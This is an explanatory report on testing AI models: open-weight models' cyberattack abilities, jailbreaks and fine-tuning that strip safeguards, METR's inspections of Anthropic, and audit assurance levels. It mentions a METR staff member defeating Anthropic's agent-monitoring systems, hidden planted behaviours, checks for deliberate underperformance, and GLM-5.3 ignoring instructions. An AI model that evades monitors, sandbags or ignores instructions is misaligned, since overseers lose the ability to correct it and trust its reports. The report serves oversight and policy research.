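The institute concludes that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyberattacks even when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind.

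UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the figures probably understate their ability a little. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and real companies usually have at least some defences.

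The gap matters because companies with access to the best closed models can look for their own security holes before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. But the July result did not show how much time these companies would have after the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Within weeks, the Chinese company Moonshot AI followed with another open-weight model, Kimi K3, which it put online on 16 July with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate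 could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

The joint team also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

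This assessment was less complete than the others because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the team could run. But it appeared four days before the planned release of the weights, when Moonshot could still have decided against it. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out about three weeks after that model's weights.

### GLM-5.3 and the size of the gap

GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI's assessment of it, dated 17 September, is the latest that NIST lists for an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

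Z.ai had already reported in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and also found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Before Z.ai published the predecessor's score as 24.4, government testers had obtained similar scores of 21.4 and 24 in two assessments.

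According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in a harder kind of test run by Irregular, a private security firm. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models depend on the test, because a model can nearly catch up on one skill while staying further behind on the rest. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3's score on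 this index matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

CAISI combines tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and chooses the values that best fit all the results under this formula:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of success at a task, or odds of 1 to 4, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, or a 71 per cent chance. The method lets testers compare models given different sets of tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe ability. Kimi K3's score was based on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the others.

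Many of these testers also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, which published the analysis by Fasano and colleagues, competes with Z.ai. In a statement that NIST published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models to announce that "American AI dominates". CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists securing American dominance of international standards among the center's tasks. These interests don't make the measurements wrong. Z.ai or anyone else can download the same weights and rerun ExploitBench, which is public, but not PortBench, whose questions CAISI keeps secret so that no developer can train on them.

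### What the weights leave out

Secret questions are necessary because a high score on a public test may partly reflect memory. Outsiders can sometimes get a model to recite a passage it has memorised, but they can't recover the full list of training texts from the weights. The weights also contain no record of the developer's decisions. For example, GLM-5.3's weights would be the same whether everyone at Z.ai had agreed on the two-week delay that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes, or someone had argued for a longer one.

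Questions from outsiders can help fill some of these gaps, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. DeepSeek published the model's weights in January 2025 with a technical report that contained little about safety. The company then submitted a paper on the model to *Nature*, which published it that September after eight experts reviewed it. According to an editorial in the journal, the reviewers pointed out that the paper lacked information on safety tests and did not estimate how easily someone could build an unsafe model from the weights. They also asked whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

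DeepSeek responded by adding a safety report that compared R1 with other companies' models on several safety tests. The report also covered dozens of languages and attempts to talk the model out of its refusals. DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rated it higher when the company's separate risk-control system was running. The lower rating is the relevant one for people who run the weights themselves. The paper acknowledged that further training could compromise the model's built-in protections, but this warning does not measure what a modified R1 could do.

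DeepSeek described how it had tried to remove leaked test questions from its data and added results from tests that appeared only after the model's release. The model could not have memorised these newer tests. Anyone with the weights could have run them, but only DeepSeek could explain how it had filtered its data. The review improved the public record considerably, but it finished eight months after the model became available to download, so it had no influence on the decision to release it.

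Outsiders can check more of this when a model is fully open. According to Zingg and colleagues, they can search the training data for test questions, read the code that filtered the data and trained the model, and retrain parts of the model to see whether they get roughly the published result. If a developer claims that its model can't help with dangerous biology because it wasn't trained on any, an outsider can search the training data for it. If just the weights are open, the outsider can only test whether the knowledge seems to be missing.

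Full openness has limits too, because the data are too vast for anyone to read and a malicious developer can plant a hidden behaviour with a few documents. Developers also often generate some of their training text with another company's closed model, which outsiders cannot examine. Publishing the data and code creates risks as well. People who find their own writing in the dataset can sue over it, and attackers can use what is published to plan better attacks. Zingg and colleagues don't recommend a single level of openness for everybody.

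Open data are perhaps most useful for experiments. Researchers who control the data can train the same model twice, once with material on a dangerous subject and once without, and compare the results. Such experiments have produced some of the best evidence about which safeguards last.

### Whether safeguards survive modification

Even without modification, a model's safeguards can be narrower than its model card suggests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used jailbreak prompts from the internet. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks they gave it, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. A model card could truthfully state that GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious cyber requests, even though the model would still help with an attack if the user didn't mention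 what it was for.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3's developer competes with Anthropic, so independent replication would be desirable. The joint British and American team did report a similar result for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

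All of these tests used the models as released. CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be. It tested the closed American models with the filters that apply to ordinary customers, and GLM-5.2 without any filters. The comparison fairly reflects what each kind of user gets, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai's refusal training was less effective than the American companies'.

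For a downloaded model, it matters more whether the safeguards survive attempts to train them away. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) studied this, mainly with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It tested eight methods of "unlearning", extra training meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, against eleven attacks. Some attacks changed only the prompt, and others changed the model itself. Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The unlearning had apparently left the knowledge in the model and only made it harder to reach.

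The same study found that modifying a model gives a cautious estimate of what new prompts might achieve. If testers could not bring out an ability by changing the weights, an attacker was unlikely to bring it out with a prompt. Tampering tests are therefore also useful for closed models, if the developer allows them.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning, more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. They performed as well as the ordinary models on unrelated subjects.

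That is a far better result than sixteen steps, though the two studies used different models and tests, so the ratio between their numbers isn't meaningful. By the formula in the EU guidelines, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, and a government or a large company could use vastly more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool found.

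Filtering takes little enough computing power for developers to use. Casper and colleagues note that it took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. O'Brien and Casper led both papers, so this is partly an assessment of their own work. Their 2026 review compares several studies and finds mixed results. The effect of filtering out a whole scientific field seems to last. Filtering works less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. Developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail.

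The review leaves open whether filtering can work for cyberattacks, where the same knowledge serves attack and defence. A developer can probably remove most virology from a model's training data and still sell a good programming assistant, but it could hardly remove material on software flaws, because a model has to understand them to fix them. Filtering therefore looks least promising for cyberattacks, a subject on which open-weight models improved quickly in 2026.

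Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that defences can only increase the work required. Thousands of open-weight language models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation. A model card can still report how much effort it took to break a safeguard, which is much more informative than saying only that the model refuses.

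### Worst-case ability and marginal risk

OpenAI ran a large tampering test before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Its researchers trained copies to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared them with the released version and other models. On one test of free-text biology answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered copy did very well on long written questions and on practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, but it was far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure.

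The altered copies performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level. In biology, at least one existing open-weight model performed about as well as the altered copies. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the risk but would not advance the frontier much, and it published the weights partly for this reason.

| What OpenAI could report about biology | Finding for gpt-oss-120b | What could make it out of date |
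|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as released | Refused, and so scored zero on one test | Anyone who trains the refusals out |
| Worst-case ability | Strong on written questions, far below experts at correcting procedures | Better training methods or tools |
| Marginal risk | Small | Nothing, as a statement about August 2025 |

A reader who saw only the zero would badly misjudge the model. Because a similar model was already available, the worst-case result alone might also make the model seem more alarming than it was. A safety document for an open-weight model should therefore report the model's behaviour as released, its worst-case ability and its marginal risk, and describe how hard the testers tried. Thinking Machines did much of this for Inkling in 2026.

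Z.ai's two models show how far a model's score at release can fall short of the worst case. According to the GLM-5.3 card, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model and every improvement came from later training, so that training alone accounts for the jump on ExploitBench. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, data and computers, so the jump does not predict what criminals would do with GLM-5.2, but it does show that more training could raise the score above GLM-5.2's. The jump surprised Z.ai, so even a developer may not know what its base model can learn.

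Marginal risk is harder to report fairly because it depends on the comparison. The best ExploitBench score for an open-weight model was about 24 per cent in June 2026. Kimi K3 then scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent. Kimi K3 added 8 points to the previous month's best open-weight score. GLM-5.3 added 22 points by the same measure, but 30 points compared with June. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each release can add a modest amount while the total increase becomes large. A developer could show the total increase by also comparing its model with the best open-weight model from a fixed earlier date.

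Developers must also decide which models belong in the comparison. A closed model may be better at hacking than any open-weight one, but its filters and its operator's monitoring keep most attackers from using it fully. Counting it as "already available" would make almost any open release look harmless. Comparing the new model with other open-weight models is more honest. As worded, however, the three US state laws don't excuse a developer from counting a risk when the information is otherwise available only from other AI models.

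Marginal risk also depends on price, because a cheaper model could add to the danger without being more capable. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

There is no settled standard for testing released weights yet. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it.

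### Separate tests for open-weight models

In June 2026, Paskov and colleagues argued that open-weight models need their own evaluation practice. Evidence from tampering tests gives this argument considerable support. An ordinary evaluation counts defences that don't come with the download, such as filters and account bans. It also usually tests the model once, as the developer built it, although people will keep modifying an open-weight model for years with methods that don't exist yet. The important tests must be done before release. Some researchers would also apply lower risk thresholds to open-weight releases.

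Tampering tests are also worth running on capable closed models, because thieves can steal weights and customers can sometimes get past safeguards through a developer's own fine-tuning service. But a closed developer that finds a dangerous ability can still tighten access, while an open-weight developer has to make the model itself safe enough or withhold the weights.

Cost is a more serious problem. A test like OpenAI's takes skilled researchers and a lot of computing power, so requiring one for every release would burden universities and small companies most. Most of their models are much weaker than open-weight models that people can already download, and for those a short comparison with the existing models should be enough. The full test could be reserved for models that approach or surpass the best open-weight models in a dangerous field.

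A tampering test can never prove the worst that attackers could do with a model, because they can keep trying long after OpenAI's researchers had to stop. A weak test might even do harm by making a claim that a model is safe look better supported than it is. Every test of what a model can't do has this weakness, which is a reason to state the testers' budget, data and methods in enough detail for others to judge the result. But a full account of how developers brought out a dangerous ability would help others do the same. Developers could publish the scores and the amount of effort, and show the method only to reviewers they trust.

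Other people can also repeat the test later. When better elicitation methods appear, a government institute that has kept a copy of GLM-5.2 can use them to retest the model and correct the 2026 assessment. It could not retest a closed model that the developer had retired unless the developer agreed to bring it back.

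## Inspections inside closed developers

Outsiders can try a closed model through the service its developer sells, but they need the developer's permission to see anything more. The best-documented inspections done with such permission are by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

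### From scope to publication

The developer and the inspector first agree on what to inspect, which can be one document, one safeguard or a question about the whole company. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its employees finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A narrow scope makes such work manageable but limits what a good result can show. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with 48 authors, three of them at METR, warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds a company's flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier version used by staff or a single customer.

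The developer decides which models, documents and employees the inspector can access. A test log that engineers kept during training, before anyone planned an inspection, is stronger evidence than a summary that the safety team wrote for the inspector. Inspectors can use interviews to learn whether staff follow the written rules and which logs to request.

Before publication, the developer reads the draft and can usually strike out confidential material. The contract determines how much power this gives the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

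Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced broader terms for later work. It gave six METR staff company computers, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

However, Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether a finding depended on the removed material. If a reviewer can't disclose this, readers can't distinguish a complete review from one whose main evidence is missing.

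### How much an inspector needs to see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued for deep access. They said that an auditor with only black-box access can't study the parts of a system separately, and so can't predict what would happen if a filter failed. Such an auditor can find failures but learns little about their causes.

An auditor with white-box access can search for failures much faster. A program can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the output, then use the result to look for prompts that get past the model's refusals. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy to bring out knowledge the model normally withholds. Tampering experiments by Che and colleagues later supported this approach. The auditor can also use the developer's records to see what the company has already tested and where to look harder.

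Developers worry that giving auditors deep access will lead to theft. Casper, Kolt and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests through an interface without receiving the weights, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. A harder objection to answer is that the tools for examining a model's internals, such as probes, are immature.

METR's published work suggests that since 2024 developers have given outside evaluators more access to their records than to their model weights. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its test of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer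 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents and written answers, and let METR interview staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apart from exceptions that METR noted, none of them redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

With this kind of access, a reviewer can dispute a company's reasoning. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and considered it little evidence of the overall risk. Some of the evidence behind the report was not public, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic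 was right to leave it out.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can catch | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between paperwork and practice; deliberate concealment |
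| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; any record, process or relevant employee | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
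| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor can check a claim such as "the model refuses requests for help with dangerous biology" more thoroughly at each higher AAL. At AAL-1, the auditor can put new questions to the model with its filters on and off. At AAL-2, the auditor can rerun the company's own test and check that customers get the version that passed it. At AAL-3, the auditor can also look for an internal version that doesn't refuse. At AAL-4, automated proofs would show whether someone had altered the company's logs, so the auditor doesn't have to take them on trust.

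In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. It recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, in which access to models and access to records increase together. The work lasted nearly three months and drew on interviews, computing data and unredacted documents, as AAL-2 requires. But METR did not test the unreleased models, although even an AAL-1 auditor would test the system under review.

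### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk that AI will automate the research that improves AI. Dangerous abilities could then arrive before companies and governments are prepared. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged AI was significantly speeding up its research but did not believe the pace had doubled. Outsiders could do little to check this because much of the evidence concerned models and experiments they had never seen.

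Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using staff time equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included training metrics, computing power for each kind of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

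*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR did learn when each model became available to most employees, so it could include models the public never saw when it measured the pace of progress.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
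| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed-up with AI | About 12 times, on average |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A figure of 1.9 means that in one year the company made nearly as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier rate. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

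The employees' figure comes from informal polls on the company's messaging system and measures something else. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI has added 80 per cent of the old pace and other causes have added 20 per cent. Hiring may be one of these other causes, since one researcher said it was probably the biggest factor.

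METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how the August report presented the evidence. Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite than the public one, with a central estimate of the speed-up just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that it exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator came to 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

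Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to a doubling in the rate of progress, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

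METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

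### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only what kinds of evidence were missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is serious, because helping every laboratory speed up would worsen the problem under investigation, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

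The public can examine the benchmark estimates, which range from 1.1 to 2.9, but has to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports a figure near two. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is perhaps the most alarming finding, and it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

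Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned in September that people were talking about "auditing" before the science could support it. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules. AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI inspector therefore often gives an expert opinion, which other experts can't challenge without the evidence. This is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't address Anthropic's concern about competitors.

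Two proposals would let more people read the full report without making it public. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving it to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it. Either would let someone other than the company judge whether the redactions were justified.

### Government testing before release

Government institutes have mostly tested models rather than examined company records. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published the results four weeks after the release and cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

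Such a test covers different questions from METR's assessment. A government laboratory can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and warn officials directly. It also doesn't depend on the developer for money. But if it has access only to the model, it can't tell whether the company followed its own release rules or how quickly its next model is improving. Where review is voluntary, as in the United States, testers depend on the developer for access until release, even if the developer plans to publish the weights. That dependence limited the tests of Kimi K3.

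The European AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand both documents and access, but it has few staff and gets some expertise from outside. METR gives it technical assistance and is also a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute. The two bodies therefore share some experts, and a mistaken method could spread from one body's inspections to the other's.

### Whether METR is independent enough

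Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Gyges's most serious objection is to METR's personal ties with AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accounting rules would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest. Gyges also points to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal, and some of its grant money came through a programme funded by a philanthropy whose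 main donors have invested in Anthropic.

METR's publications are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. In May it rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, and in November it criticised the wording of the August report and told readers how much it could not show them. This doesn't fully answer Gyges, because nobody knows what a more distant inspector would have asked for. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

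During the same assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, lists one contributor who has since moved to Anthropic, one who has moved to OpenAI and one who now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

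Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's free tokens and borrowed computers are hard to reconcile with the rule against dependence. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Having several evaluators makes it easier for one to contradict another, but Anthropic can still dismiss any of them just as easily.

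*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stronger protections:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.
- From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company under audit would pay.
- A separate body would accredit auditors and could strike them off. The model is the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

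The last two would help most, because they address the power to hire and dismiss. Illinois's audit duty leaves that power with the developer.

### Short timetables and refused requests

Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work. That may be enough to reach a reasoned opinion about one company's research speed, but it is far too little to look for things the company wants to hide.

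Slow publication is another problem. METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. By then it had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An audit's finding that a service is safe can become wrong within days if the service gets a new filter setting or a new tool.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends setting the frequency of checks by how fast the thing being checked changes. An auditor could examine a company's management and safety culture in depth at long intervals, review each major release or incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the live service continuously. The auditor would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when they no longer hold.

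A developer can also narrow an inspection while it is under way. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from a refusal without adequate justification, and that an arbiter settle disputes. METR could disclose that the check had not happened, which is a weaker response but still lets readers know that the question remains open.

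### Protecting trade secrets

Developers have reason to fear leaks from inspectors as well as from their own staff. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

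Inspectors can reduce this danger by working on the developer's machines, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, but the company might then be able to watch what they look at. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments in which the auditor can't copy the model and the company can't see the tests. It also suggests letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, or dividing the work so that no single auditor sees everything. But dividing the work can leave nobody able to judge the company as a whole, so a lead auditor would still need broad access.

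### Why open-weight developers need inspectors too

A company that publishes weights also has unreleased models, security systems and internal arguments about risk, which outsiders cannot examine by downloading the published files. Security matters most before release. GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model for the two weeks before Z.ai published its weights, and a thief who took the weights during that time could have defeated the purpose of the delay. Someone who downloaded the weights in September could not tell from them how well Z.ai had guarded them in August, but an inspector could have checked who was able to copy them.

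Published weights also don't show how a developer uses its models internally. A developer may run a stronger model, or one without refusals, for its own research and release only a smaller one. Inspectors need access to usage records and staff to find out what such a model can do and which company systems it can reach. METR studied the risk at Anthropic that AI could speed up the development of more AI. That risk does not depend on whether the company later releases the weights of the resulting model.

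The decision to release a model's weights deserves the closest inspection because nobody can reverse it. OpenAI let outsiders comment on the tampering test for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. METR reviewed the method and in October 2025 published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response. A reviewer can help improve such a test before release, while the developer can still act on the result. An inspector could also ask what result would have led the company to withhold the model, and whether it set that limit before seeing the scores.

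Few of the best-known open-weight developers seem to have had this kind of inspection. METR lists Meta and OpenAI among its partners, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Cost is a fair objection for smaller companies. At the estimated price, even an AAL-1 audit would add 3 to 6 per cent to the $10 million that IBM spent on its small Granite 3 8B model. As with tampering tests, it makes sense to concentrate inspections on models that may surpass every other open-weight model in a dangerous field. Their developers could start with a short inspection of the tampering test, the security of the weights and the record of the decision to publish.

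## Experiments on proving which model is running and where it came from

An inspector's findings apply to one set of weights. A customer who uses the model through a service months later cannot see which weights produce the answers. The company running the service could save money by switching to a smaller model or by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). It could also make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

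Researchers have therefore looked for technical evidence of which model is running, which earlier model it came from and what data its developer trained it on. Good evidence would let outsiders rely less on trusted people inside the company.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A checker who puts the same question to the service and to a trusted copy of the model will often get different answers, even if the service is honest. A language model's output is normally partly random. Turning the randomness off doesn't remove every difference, because computers round numbers in different orders and a tiny difference can change a word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off, produced 80 different outputs.

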